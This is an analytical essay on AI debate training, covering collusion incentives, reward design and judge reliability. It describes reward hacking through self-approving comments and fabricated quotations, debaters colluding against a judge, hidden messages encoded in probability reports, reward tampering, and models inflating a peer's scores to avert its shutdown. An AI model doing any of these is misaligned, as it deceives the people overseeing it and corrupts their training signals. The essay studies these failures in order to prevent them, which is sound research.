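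Other models failed less visibly. A Llama model trained on mathematics earned increasing reward while its test results got worse. Only a version of Qwen with extra mathematical training improved steadily. Rahman and colleagues trace the difference to whether a model's reasoning supported its answers before this training began. Majority-vote training helped a Llama base model after they trained it further on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked examples that spelled out the reasoning. It did not help when the examples gave only the final solutions.

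### How a wrong answer wins

Majority-vote training can also fail on individual questions, long before every answer turns to 0. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, studied models that train repeatedly on the same unlabelled questions. The model gradually settles on a single answer to each question, and on hard questions that answer is often wrong.

Suppose the model answers a multiple-choice question eight times and gives B four times, D three times and another answer once. The simplest version of the method changes each answer's score by its share of the samples multiplied by (reward − average reward). The average reward is 0.5, because the four samples that match the winner earn 1 and the other four earn 0. B's score moves by 0.5 × 0.5 = +0.25, D's by 0.375 × (−0.5) = −0.19, and the third answer's by −0.06. B's lead of one sample is enough to raise its score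 and lower D's, which makes B more likely to win the next vote too.

Hwang and colleagues derive the odds for two answers that start almost level. If training can adjust each answer's score separately and takes small steps, then

P(the runner-up wins) ≈ P(Y > g / (σ√η))

where g is the initial gap between the two scores, η is the size of a training step, σ measures the randomness of the votes, and Y is a standard normal variable. In one of their simulated examples, the runner-up wins 30% of the time. By the same formula, steps a quarter as large would double the right-hand side and reduce its chances to about 15%. Slower training thus makes the outcome less random, but it does so by favouring the answer the model already preferred, right or wrong.

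In a real network, an update to one answer also moves the others, which shifts these odds. Hwang and colleagues counted a question as locked in once one answer had reached a probability of 95%. In runs that continued for 300 steps, 1,792 questions reached that point, and no other answer overtook the winner in any of them.

### When agreement can stand in for an answer key

The opposing results are just as solid but come from different conditions. Wilson and colleagues found that in five models, majority votes and true answers initially pushed training in almost exactly the same direction. Each problem accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it, and the rest came from the other problems in the batch. In one model's first batch, the majority was wrong on 76 of the problems they analysed, yet the update as a whole pushed the model towards the right answer on 82% of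 these.

After 20 steps of majority-vote training, the model also did better on problems it had not trained on. Its majority answer had been wrong on 66 hard test problems, and it was now correct on 13 of them. Only 3 of 68 majority answers that had been correct became wrong.

Training on true labels still worked better than training on majority votes. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, the accuracy of a 64-sample majority rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote training and to 84.5% with true labels. The gains in single-answer accuracy were much closer, at 23.7 percentage points with majority-vote training and 26.2 with true labels. Majority-vote training mostly taught the model to give, on its first try, the answer it would otherwise have reached by voting.

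These runs were short, with 26 steps of 256 new problems each. That is less than a quarter of the 29,000 available, so wrong votes on any one problem had little chance to build up. Wilson and colleagues expect trouble when the same problems return many times, as they did in Rahman and colleagues' experiments. With 1,024 questions and 64 per step, the model that answered 0 had been through the whole set about 50 times. Repetition alone doesn't explain the collapse, though, because the mathematically trained Qwen model didn't collapse despite the repetition.

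Another way to keep agreement honest is to match against models that cannot move. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had a model write eight solutions to each of 6,000 grade-school problems and kept up to two whose answer matched a target. The model then trained on the solutions that remained. The target was the consensus of three other models, the model's own majority answer, or the true answer. The gains on a harder mathematics test, in percentage points, were:

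| Target answer | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own majority | +1.5 | +9.0 |
| Consensus of three other models | +4.5 | +8.5 |
| True answer | +5.5 | +10.5 |

Using the consensus of other models produced about four fifths of the gain that true answers did, at both model sizes. For the larger model, using its own majority answer worked just as well, probably because it was already right often enough. Liu ran each version only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

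The three outside models received no training, so they were not rewarded for agreeing with the learner and could not drift towards 0 with it. Two debaters who share a match bonus are each rewarded for moving towards the other, so they can drift together. Debaters are also usually copies of one model, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Liu found an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of repeated samples from one model, compared with 0.47 between models from different families.

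### Mistakes that everyone shares

Even fixed outside models don't help when they all give the same wrong answer. Liu gives a formula for how often this happens. If M models are all wrong on a fraction q of questions, and each wrong model gives the most popular wrong answer with probability s, they agree on a wrong answer on a fraction q × s^M of questions. With four models that are all wrong on 10% of questions, this fraction is 0.6% when s is 0.5 and 6.6% when s is 0.9.

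On 530 competition-level mathematics problems, four models from different families never agreed on a wrong answer. On 198 graduate science questions, six answers they agreed on were marked wrong, but two of these were correct answers in an unexpected format. The other four errors came from shared habits. For example, on a question about a particle accelerator, all four models made the same assumption and answered 2,500 revolutions when the reference answer was 3,536. On a broad test with up to ten options per question, the models agreed on a wrong answer 14.3% of the time.

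A learner rewarded for matching these models would get the full reward whenever it repeated a mistake they share. Nobody can measure s for the value part of a question like the car ban, because that part has no right or wrong answer.

### The same answer for different reasons

Matching answers can also hide disagreement about the reasons for them. Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, illustrate this with three agents who agree that atropine is the right drug for a dangerously slow heartbeat but give three incompatible explanations of how it works.

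They had three copies of a model answer about 1,000 medical questions, first alone and then after one round of debate. They compared the reasoning of agents who chose the same answer, measuring how often matching steps contradicted each other and how similar the steps were in meaning:

| | Contradictions before debate | Contradictions after debate | Similarity before debate | Similarity after debate |
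|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (multiple choice, four options) | 10.4% | 3.5% | 0.801 | 0.787 |
| MedThink-Bench (three to ten options) | 14.4% | 5.4% | 0.801 | 0.769 |

The agents contradicted each other less after the debate, but their reasoning also became slightly less alike. The drop in contradictions is the weaker finding because the comparison leaves out the questions on which no two agents gave the same answer after the debate, about 15% of the total. If these count as complete contradictions, the debating agents contradict each other more than agents who never debated. The drop in similarity is small on MedQA and clearer on MedThink-Bench. The models received no training in this experiment, so it shows the effect of ordinary prompted debate without any bonus.

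When Wang and Yang improved the instructions, requiring each agent to support every claim with a named medical fact and to say whether it agreed with specific claims by the others, similarity rose during the debate instead of falling. It went from 0.835 to 0.912 on MedQA, while contradictions fell from 11.7% to 9.8%.

In a policy decision, the reasons can matter as much as the answer. Suppose Alice supports the car ban because she expects faster buses, while Bob expects slower ones but thinks cleaner air is worth the delay. The council needs to hear about that disagreement before it decides how many buses to buy. A match bonus would pay Alice and Bob in full even if neither mentioned the disagreement.

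## What training experiments show, and the case against competition

The DeepMind mathematics experiments show what debaters learn when their rewards are opposed and contain no shared term. Kenton and colleagues trained Alice and Bob to compete for the judge's votes. They also trained the same model in two other ways. In one, Alice had no opponent and earned the share of votes that accepted her answer. In the other, she earned a reward whenever her answer matched the answer key, regardless of the judge's votes.

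The judge did not change during training and could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. Alice started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the training the judge was grading a model that was better at math.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no opponent | 72.6% |
| Judge, after Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

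Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The two-percentage-point difference is small and comes from four debate runs, three runs without an opponent and one with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is really higher, but warn that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

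After the peak, Alice's accuracy fell when she had no opponent, even though her reward kept rising. When she debated Bob, it levelled off and stayed near its best. This matters more than the peak itself, because developers with an answer key can stop training at the peak, but they couldn't recognise it on a question like the car ban.

### How reliable the judge stayed

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares its verdicts with the answer key. The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts have no relation to the truth. Suppose Alice submits 100 solutions, of which 70 are right, and the judge votes once on each:

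| | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Alice's average reward | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 65 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Later in training | 69 of 70 | 25 of 30 | 0.94 | 0.29 |

Alice earns more in the second row without solving any more problems, because she has learned to get her mistakes accepted. Researchers call this reward hacking. In the experiment, the coefficient fell steadily when Alice had no opponent and stayed level for much longer when she had one.

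Without an opponent, she wrote comments into her solutions that approved of her own work in the voice of the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a pile during the day, and a secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 is done by lunchtime, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. Alice answered 128 because she assumed that letter 9 would be on top of the pile after lunch, but it might already have been typed or might arrive later. She padded her solution with remarks that Bob could find no flaw in it and that the judge would easily follow it. The judge repeated her reasoning and accepted it.

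An opponent had a strong incentive to attack such an assumption. In one debate, Alice calculated the minimum of an expression using a value that the quantities in the problem could never reach. Bob pointed this out within a 100-word limit, and the judge ruled against her.

Kenton and colleagues checked whether self-play was making the two roles cycle instead of improve by pairing each version of Alice with slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Alice improved until about 40% of the way through training and Bob until about 25%, with no clear cycling.

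### The critic who was told to be honest

Bob's standard instructions called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions, raise only errors that changed the final answer, and regard misleading the judge as a failure. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when he behaved just like a Bob instructed to make the strongest case against Alice.

This result is encouraging for preventing collusion. A Bob who approves whatever Alice writes would be useless to the judge, and opposed rewards trained him to stop approving, even when his instructions asked him to approve. He earned 1 − v, so whenever he confirmed a solution, he gave up votes that an objection might have won. A large enough bonus for agreement would have pushed him towards approving wrong solutions too.

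But Bob also stopped confirming correct solutions. Some of his late objections identified steps that Alice had skipped. Others were quibbles, such as whether the problem meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles seldom won a majority but sometimes won him a vote or two, which was more than he would have earned by confirming that the solution was correct.

### Two debaters told to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also gave the debaters instructions that resemble a joint plan against the judge. They told Alice to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer, and Bob to defend her if she was wrong and attack her if she was right. If both had obeyed, the judge would have heard both debaters argue for every false answer.

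They ran this version with a deliberately weakened judge, which could not reason privately and had to answer in under fifty words. At first Alice followed her instruction to give a wrong answer, and sometimes revealed the instruction in what she wrote. Later she ignored it and solved the problems. Peak accuracy was about the same as with ordinary instructions, although the judge was less reliable.

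This is only a mild test of collusion, partly because something other than opposition may have changed Alice's behaviour. She also abandoned the instruction when she trained alone, after about 20% of the training steps. Solving the problem was an easier way to get the judge's approval than inventing a convincing mistake.

Bob's instruction also conflicted with his reward only when Alice was wrong, because he was then supposed to defend her, which would lose him votes. When she was right, he was supposed to attack her, which was the way to earn reward anyway. As Alice became more accurate, Bob could follow the instruction on most problems without losing reward. He kept inventing arithmetic errors until the end, and the weakened judge still accepted them.

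Most importantly, the total reward was fixed, so the plan could not raise both debaters' rewards. The experiment therefore shows debaters abandoning a plan that could not benefit them both, but not what they would do if it could, as it might with a consensus bonus. Kenton and colleagues call prompted misalignment a relatively mild stress test and leave learned misalignment to future work. In their plain-language account, they add that models that already collude before training could fool the judge together.

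### When the critic fools the judge

Opposed rewards removed one kind of failure but encouraged another, in which Bob exploited the judge's preference for long arguments. In early runs, his critiques grew longer and longer. He soon won on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited him to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward in proportion to the excess. They think debaters will hack the judge unless developers restrict them in some similar way.

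Even with the limit, Bob used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject Alice's "catastrophic" error. He made up quotations from her solution when arguing before the weakened judge.

A word limit also has a drawback for hard questions. If Bob cannot explain the flaw in the car ban in 150 words, he will talk about something simpler. The limit may suppress the same objections as a consensus bonus, though here Alice and Bob do not both benefit from leaving them out.

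Wells and colleagues (2026) found similar behaviour in a concurrent study. They trained a Qwen model in both roles on easier mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. The critic learned to condemn solutions in harsh, emotive language whether or not they were wrong. In a four-turn version, it first called the solution correct and then attacked it in the last statement, when Alice could no longer reply. As a result, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

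Alice's accuracy still rose, which is possible because training depends on the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers. If Bob's bluster cuts Alice's reward to 0.3 for a right answer and 0.1 for a wrong one, she still earns more by being right. But the accuracy collapse in DeepMind's unrestricted runs suggests that this difference can disappear.

Kenton and colleagues think the two studies differ mainly in difficulty. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, so Wells and colleagues limited the length of its private reasoning to leave room for improvement. Their illustrative results also come from a single random seed per set-up.

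Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, using a critic that did not learn worked no better than having no opponent. But Gould and colleagues (2026), who imitated training by sampling many arguments and keeping the best, found that criticism improved accuracy while optimising the critic added little. This matters for collusion because a critic that never learns from rewards cannot learn to keep quiet in return for a bonus, though Alice could still learn which mistakes it always misses.

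### The price of an honest concession

Critics of opposed rewards can point out that Bob stops confirming solutions. Suppose Alice is right on 75% of problems, and an honest Bob confirms 90% of her right solutions and 20% of her wrong ones. When he confirms a solution, the chance that it is right rises from 75% to 93%. If he attacks everything, the judge learns nothing from his decision to attack and has to work out whether each objection is sound. With eight votes, a quibble that wins one vote earns Bob a reward of 0.125, while a concession that convinces the whole panel earns him nothing.

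Irving and colleagues partly answer this in their 2018 proposal, in which a debater never has to lie. If Bob thinks Alice is right, he can give the same answer at the start and expect half the votes. The DeepMind format removes this option because Bob is always the critic and gives no answer of his own.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, each debater defended an assigned answer to two-option reading-comprehension questions, and that answer was wrong half the time. Training the debaters to win still made the judge more accurate. Assigning sides also guarantees that the debaters disagree. Wells and colleagues found that when debaters each proposed their own solution, they often gave essentially the same one and then argued over minor details.

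Letting debaters choose their answers does not help one who discovers a mistake halfway through the debate, because switching answers means losing. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that this rule would be unnatural between people, who learn from each other as they talk. They justify it on the grounds that both debaters should already know the best arguments by the end of training, but debaters do not yet know them during training.

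Developers could reward concessions while keeping the total reward fixed. Suppose Bob receives 0.2 for conceding and Alice receives the other 0.8. Bob will then concede whenever he expects less than a fifth of the votes. But he will also concede when Alice is wrong and the flaw is very hard to explain, so the reward for conceding has to stay small. There is little evidence on such rules. Preliminary DeepMind runs that allowed draws did no better than training without an opponent.

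A reward for honesty may not be enough either. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze Alice and rewarded Bob for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whether that meant supporting or opposing her. He improved only slowly. When they rewarded him just for saying whether Alice was right, he learned to do it well. He could tell whether she was right but had trouble convincing the judge. Both rewards required an answer key.

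The DeepMind team defends the aggressive Bob on the grounds that users see only Alice's opening answer. The team compares him to a highly motivated defence attorney whose false arguments are acceptable if they make that answer better. This reasoning works for training, but a city council that reads the debate itself would be exposed to all of Bob's bluffs.

### A collaborative alternative

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, first posted in October 2025, makes a broader case against competition. It proposes a protocol called ColMAD, short for Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate, in which both debaters should want the judge to know more. Their shared utility is

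u_A = u_B = I(Y; m | X₀, M)

Here Y is the correct answer, m is a debater's new message, X₀ is the two models' first answers, and M is the messages so far. The symbol I denotes mutual information, the amount by which the new message reduces uncertainty about Y. A true and relevant fact scores well, while a repeated point or empty boast scores nothing.

The paper compares this with a competitive debate in which each debater defends a fixed answer. It treats the arguments as cheap talk, messages that don't directly affect the sender's reward. If the debater on the wrong side can always sound as convincing as the one on the right side, the result is what game theorists call a babbling equilibrium, in which a sensible judge ignores both debaters and is wrong as often as without a debate.

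The proof excludes by assumption the central claim of the 2018 proposal, that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. It also compares the competitive equilibrium that is worst for the judge with the collaborative equilibrium that is best for the judge. According to the paper, competitive debates can have informative equilibria too, so the proof shows only that competition alone doesn't guarantee an improvement. This is a fair warning, and it is consistent with DeepMind's experience that opposed rewards need further rules.

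Rewards for agreement do no better under the same analysis. If debaters discard whatever they disagree about, the judge can learn no more from what remains than from the full exchange, and does worse whenever a discarded disagreement would have corrected the verdict.

To test the idea, the researchers asked pairs of models to find errors in GPT-4's answers. GPT-4's tasks were to write mathematics problems to a specification, check facts against evidence, and decide whether questions were answerable. Even in ColMAD, each debater had an answer to defend, but it was also instructed to supply missing evidence, accept the other side's valid points, name a weakness in its own argument, and state its confidence. A program checked that quotations were genuine.

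The table shows average F2 scores over ten runs. F2 combines the share of errors a method finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and gives more weight to finding errors. The first model in each pair also acted as judge.

| Models | Better model alone | Collaborative | Consensus-seeking | Competitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 | 81.0 | 83.5 | 82.1 | 62.1 |
| Llama 3.1, GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 83.1 | 82.4 | 71.0 |
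| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.9 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.1, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 79.8 | 77.2 | 60.8 |

Collaborative debate (ColMAD) scored 12 to 37 points higher than competitive debate. Competitive debaters often misrepresented the task's requirements or made overconfident claims, and extra rounds made their results worse. Part of the gap arose because ColMAD skipped the debate whenever the two models agreed at the start. Competitive debate improved when given the same shortcut, but it still scored lower.

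The advantage over the better single model was much smaller, and it disappeared with GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Small. It also depended on using two different models. When two copies of GPT-4o-mini debated, every form of debate did worse than the model alone. This is a serious limitation because debate training usually relies on copies of one model.

Competition does not always do so badly with prompted models. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues its case to the judge. Debate did better once the judge was capable enough, including with much newer models such as Opus 4.6 as debater and Opus 4.5 as judge.

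The main difficulty in applying the ColMAD results to debate training is that ColMAD only gave its models different instructions and didn't train them on any of the three utilities. DeepMind's Honest Broker also had cooperative instructions, but training on its reward gradually overrode them. The table therefore shows how models behave when asked to compete or collaborate, while training would eventually produce whatever behaviour the reward favours.

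### What would replace the correct answer?

The ColMAD paper suggests training debaters on information gain as a next step, which is feasible with an answer key. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 50% chance that the buses will get stuck, and a message moves this to 90%. Developers could reward both debaters with the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the message changed the judge's probability for the correct answer. The reward would be log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85, if the buses get stuck, and log₂(0.1/0.5), or about −2.32, if they do not. For a judge whose confidence is accurate on average, the mean reward equals the mutual information between the message and the correct answer.

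Both debaters have the same interest under this reward, but they can pursue it only by informing the judge. It is a shared term that does not pay for collusion. It does, however, need Y, and the obvious label-free substitute is the judge's own confidence. A judge at 50% has one bit of uncertainty, and a judge at 90% has 0.47, whichever answer is correct:

| What the message does | Payment with an answer key | Payment for the judge's confidence |
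|---|---|---|
| Moves the judge to 90% on the correct answer | +0.85 | +0.53 |
| Moves the judge to 90% on the wrong answer | −2.32 | +0.53 |

Once developers remove the answer key, the collaborative reward becomes a bonus for the judge's confidence, with the same faults as a bonus for consensus. Alice and Bob get the same reward for jointly misleading the judge as for informing it, and they lose reward if one of them raises a sound objection that brings the judge back to 50%.

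A stronger model could supply the missing answer. Kenton and colleagues suggest using one as a stand-in for the truth when testing debate on fuzzier tasks, while a weaker judge provides the training reward. If the stronger model's opinion entered the reward itself, both debaters would gain by moving the judge towards the stronger model's mistakes. Developers might instead train debaters to collaborate on questions with known answers and hope that they keep collaborating on policy questions. That would avoid rewarding them for a wrong answer about the car ban, but the ColMAD experiments involved no training, so they cannot show whether the collaboration would last. The question also asks how much inconvenience cleaner air is worth, and no model can supply the correct answer to that part because none exists.

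### Demski's scoring rule

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski proposed another way to encourage honest concession. The judge scores each statement as the debate proceeds. A debater gains 1 point for an apparently decisive objection and loses 2 when the other side decisively answers it. A debater who concedes scores 0. Each successful objection therefore reduces the combined score by 1 point.

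The larger penalty is meant to stop a losing debater from lying instead of conceding. Suppose Alice has only a false reply left, and it will earn her 1 point because the judge will believe it at first. After her turn, the debate ends with probability p; otherwise, Bob exposes her. If she loses 1 point when exposed, lying earns her 1 − (1 − p) = p on average, which is always better than conceding. If she loses 2 points, lying earns her 1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which is worse than conceding when p is below one half.

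The same penalty can silence an honest debater. Suppose Bob raises the ring-road flaw and the judge accepts it, but Alice then has a 60% chance of talking the judge out of it, after which the debate ends:

| | Bob's score | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|
| Bob concedes | 0 | 0 |
| Bob raises the flaw, losing an exchange costs 2 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| Bob raises the flaw, losing an exchange costs 1 | +0.4 | −0.4 |

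Both debaters do better if Bob says nothing under the 2-point penalty, but he speaks when gains and losses are equal. Demski was responding to Kovařík's argument against penalising both debaters when the judge is confused. Demski acknowledged that the worry about cooperation applied to this game whenever the debaters were not already honest.

In the comments, another researcher raised the standard objection that debaters without zero-sum rewards may have an incentive to collude. Demski replied that the worry "over-anthropomorphizes the training process". If training is myopic, meaning it rewards each move only for its immediate result, the players in a prisoner's dilemma will learn to defect.

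This is a good reply when debaters must cooperate to stay silent, as they must with a small consensus bonus. It also fits the evidence that common training methods rarely produce cartels based on threats. But it does not help in the ring-road example, where Bob loses by speaking even if he considers only Alice's next reply, so myopic training would teach him to concede. Demski also acknowledged that some training methods would not produce defection, and that a trained model might develop its own goals and collude to pursue them.

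Demski withdrew most of the case for the rule after a discussion with Rohin Shah, who later co-authored the DeepMind study. If a dishonest debater can always find another convincing reply, the judge cannot tell honest debaters from dishonest ones under any scoring rule. If such replies run out, an honest debater can win under zero-sum scoring too. In an edit to the post, Demski concedes that it offers little argument for preferring non-zero-sum rewards.

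Demski is right that if researchers could detect lies inside a neural network, they would want to penalise them, and that doing so would stall training in a debate where one side has to lie. The 2018 rules avoid this problem because they don't require either side to lie. The penalty also need not add a shared term to the debaters' rewards, because developers could take points from the debater who lied and give them to the opponent.

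## When opposed scores do not make opponents

Developers can make the debaters' rewards add up to 1 in every debate, but this does not guarantee that the debaters care only about those rewards. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, model an AI agent as having a payoff of its own, which the designer does not know, and add the designer's reward to it. If Alice's own payoff is uA and Bob's is uB, the total at stake is

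1 + uA + uB

The developers fix the sum of the debaters' scores at 1, but not the sum of their utilities, uA + uB. If the debaters can raise uA + uB by how they argue, both may gain from the same debate, whoever wins.

### When a win matters more to one side

Every sumo bout has one winner and one loser, yet some wrestlers lose on purpose. Duggan and Levitt, in *Winning Isn't Everything* (2002), traced this to the tournament rules. Each of 66 wrestlers fights 15 bouts, and those with at least eight wins rise in the official ranking while the rest fall. A typical win is worth about three places, but the eighth win is worth about 11 places.

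Suppose a wrestler with seven wins and seven losses meets one with eight wins and six losses on the last day. The first has about 11 places to gain, and the second has about three to lose. Duggan and Levitt estimate that each place is worth roughly $3,000 a year, so the bout is worth about $33,000 to the first wrestler and $9,000 to the second. If the second loses on purpose, the two together gain about $24,000. The wrestlers they overtake in the ranking bear the cost.

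The study covers nearly every top-level bout from January 1989 to January 2000, more than 32,000 among 281 wrestlers. If all the wrestlers were equally good, 19.6% would finish with seven wins and 19.6% with eight. In fact, 12.2% finished with seven and 26.0% with eight. On the last day, wrestlers who needed the win and faced someone who did not won about 25 percentage points more often than expected. The excess was about 15 points the day before, and there was none on day 11.

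To test whether wrestlers who need a win simply try harder, Duggan and Levitt looked at what happened when the same two men next met. The wrestler who had won the crucial bout then lost about 10 percentage points more often than before it. Results returned to normal at the meeting after that. Wrestlers who had lost the crucial bout showed no such drop. Extra effort cannot easily explain this pattern, which is consistent with the winner returning the favour by losing the next match.

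The excess wins also disappeared when the press was investigating match-rigging and when the opponent was competing for a prize. Bouts showed no sign of rigging when both men needed the win. Two former wrestlers had publicly named 29 colleagues as corrupt and 14 as honest. In bouts between two men named as corrupt, the one who needed the win had a win rate 26 percentage points higher than usual, while bouts involving a man named as honest showed no significant excess.

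In *Corruption in Professional Sumo*, Dietl, Lang and Werner (2010) found that rigging declined after January 2000 and returned between 2003 and 2006. They also found that the extra value of the eighth win disappeared and came back over roughly the same period. The decline followed a wave of press allegations, so scrutiny may explain part of it. In February 2011, text messages on wrestlers' phones exposed the practice.

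Debate training has no ranking like sumo's, but developers could easily create a similar incentive. If they kept only debaters that won at least eight of 15 test debates, a debater with seven wins would gain more from winning its last debate than an opponent that already had eight. Developers can avoid this by counting every vote equally and giving no extra reward for reaching a particular number of wins.

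Models may also respond to stakes that nobody meant to give them. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) reports that models sometimes protect another model without being asked to. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some inflated a weak model's scores to keep it above the shutdown threshold. A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the effect but found no significant difference when the colleague at risk was a human employee, so the behaviour may have little to do with loyalty among AI systems. The models were also grading their peers, not competing with them for reward.

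### Aims that cost no votes

A debater can pursue a second aim while still trying to win. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debater who argues, correctly, that a bridge is unsafe but also wants the judge to blame neglected maintenance. The debater can win with true evidence while choosing evidence that points towards maintenance. They write the debater's objective as the task score plus λ times the hidden aim. This has the same form as a reward with a shared term, except that the developers didn't write the second term and may not know about it.

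Holland and colleagues study a protocol where Alice reports a probability for each step of a long computation and Bob may challenge any report. Alice hides a message in her reports by shifting each one slightly up or down. If each shift is smaller than 1/(16d), her chance of winning hardly changes. Here d is at least 150 and grows with how sensitive the computation is to small errors.

The information in the transcript grows with the number of steps times the square of the shift. When d is 150, the shift must stay below about 0.0004, so Alice needs something like millions of steps to reveal much.

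The remedy lets Bob challenge the average error over the last W reports. Random errors mostly cancel out in the average but a constant shift does not, so Bob can detect shifts about √W times smaller. When Alice's claim is true, honest reporting still wins at least 60% of the time, while a shift large enough for the new test to detect wins less than 1% of the time. The judge has to do more checking with this test.

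This works if Bob wants to win. But if he is a copy of Alice and has the same hidden aim, he has to weigh the votes he would gain by exposing her against that aim. If pursuing the aim loses neither debater any votes, both rewards stay the same, so training on opposed rewards does not remove it. Bergemann and colleagues show that a designer can discipline agents with unknown biases by making each one's reward depend on what the other does, but their construction requires the designer to know in advance the few ways the biases could vary.

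### Bets that both debaters expect to win

Two debaters with exactly opposite goals can still cooperate if they expect different things to happen. Donald Hobson raised this in response to Kovařík's 2020 argument for zero-sum rewards, and Kovařík agreed. In Kovařík's own example, he thinks a sweet is chocolate and an enemy thinks it is poison, so both are happy for Kovařík to eat it.

Suppose the city has commissioned a traffic simulation of the car ban, and neither debater has seen the result. Alice thinks there is a 70% chance that it supports the ban, and Bob thinks the chance is 30%. If both urge the judges to follow the simulation, each thinks they have a 70% chance of winning, compared with 50% if they keep arguing. Their expected rewards add up to 1.4, although their actual rewards will still add up to 1. Neither then has a reason to tell the judges what is wrong with the simulation.

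Kovařík replied that he had assumed the debaters were copies of each other, which rules out most such cases. He could not see how copies would come to disagree during a debate, but admitted this was not a strong argument. Copies can disagree because repeated samples from one model do not all make the same mistakes, and in the DeepMind experiments each debater reasoned privately before speaking.

However, copies have a reason to distrust such a bet. If Bob usually reasons as Alice does, his enthusiasm for the simulation should make her wonder what he has noticed. Hobson therefore meant disagreements that persist even when each side knows what the other believes.

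Training also works against these bets because rewards depend on the votes actually won. If Alice and Bob make the same kind of bet in a thousand debates, they cannot both win 70% of them. The overconfident one loses reward and becomes less willing to bet. The problem is therefore most serious for debaters that plan from their own beliefs in situations they rarely encountered in training.

### Different ideas of winning

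A model may learn to pursue something that only accompanied winning during training. Hobson imagined a judge who rewards a debater by pressing a button. A finger touches the button, the button moves and a current flows, all at once. One debater might learn to seek the finger's contact with the button, while the other learns to avoid the current. They could then achieve both goals by unplugging the button and putting it in the judge's hand.

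A more ordinary case could arise when judges write an opinion before they vote. Suppose Alice has learned to seek praise in the opinion, and Bob has learned to seek votes. In training, praise and votes nearly always go together. But if the debaters can get the judges to call the car ban admirable and then reject it on a technicality, Alice gets the praise and Bob gets the votes, while the council learns nothing about the ring road.

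Hobson thought debate could still work if both debaters learned the same substitute for winning, which is more likely when one model plays both roles. But the model might still learn a separate idea of success for each role if the roles differ a lot, as in the DeepMind experiments, where Bob is always the critic. Letting the model propose answers in both roles should reduce this risk.

Using a single model for both debaters also has a drawback, because the two copies can share a goal. They are opponents if each wants the judge's vote, but allies if both want the judge to end up satisfied. Training corrects the shared goal whenever pursuing it loses a debater votes. If the judges are equally satisfied whoever wins, the goal can persist alongside the desire to win.

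### Tampering with the debate

The hack in the 2018 proposal lets both debaters win from then on. Whether Bob would report it depends on how much he cares about later debates. Suppose the hack would succeed with probability p and give both debaters a reward of 1, instead of the usual 0.5, in each of the next N debates. Bob gains 0.5 by reporting Alice, because he wins the current debate. He gains 0.5 × p × N on average by staying silent, so silence is the better choice for him when pN is greater than 1. With a 1% chance of success, that means he would need to expect more than 100 further debates.

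A debater who cares only about the current debate has no such reason to stay silent. Reporting Alice gives him the maximum reward of 1 if the judge believes him and the hack cannot produce a higher reward.

Irving and colleagues also worried about debaters who manipulate the judge. They thought a single short sentence was unlikely to do this, so keeping statements short would give the opponent time to warn the judge. Developers might notice if an early attempt at manipulation succeeded, for example because one debater began to win whenever it spoke first. But they would get no warning if the first successful attempt already put the system beyond their control.

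Debate is safer if the debaters stay honest throughout training, and also if it can correct a sudden, large attempt at deception. But if it is safe only because no debater has tried to deceive, it probably cannot withstand a serious attempt.

Hobson hoped that truly opposed debaters would block each other's tampering, since any given result would be bad for at least one of them. Kovařík thought it was a mistake to rely on this. Any advanced AI system might tamper with its reward, so developers need to prevent tampering by other means, such as isolating the system, before they ask two copies to debate.

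### Penalties that only one debater pays

Even the written rewards may not add up to a fixed total once developers add rules about length or format. In the DeepMind experiments, a debater who exceeded the word limit lost reward, but the other debater did not gain it. Kenton and colleagues also replaced a debater's whole reward with −1 if its private reasoning was not in the required format. If Bob broke that rule in a debate that Alice won by six votes to two, she would still receive 0.75, and the total would be −0.25 instead of 1.

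The format penalty gives the debaters little to gain together because either can easily avoid it alone. The length penalty can matter more. Suppose Bob needs 50 extra words to explain the rush-hour queue. They would raise his share of the votes by 0.03, and the penalty for them is 0.05:

| Rule | Change in Bob's reward if he explains | Change in Alice's reward if he explains |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | +0.03 | −0.03 |
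| Bob pays the penalty | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Bob pays the penalty to Alice | −0.02 | +0.02 |

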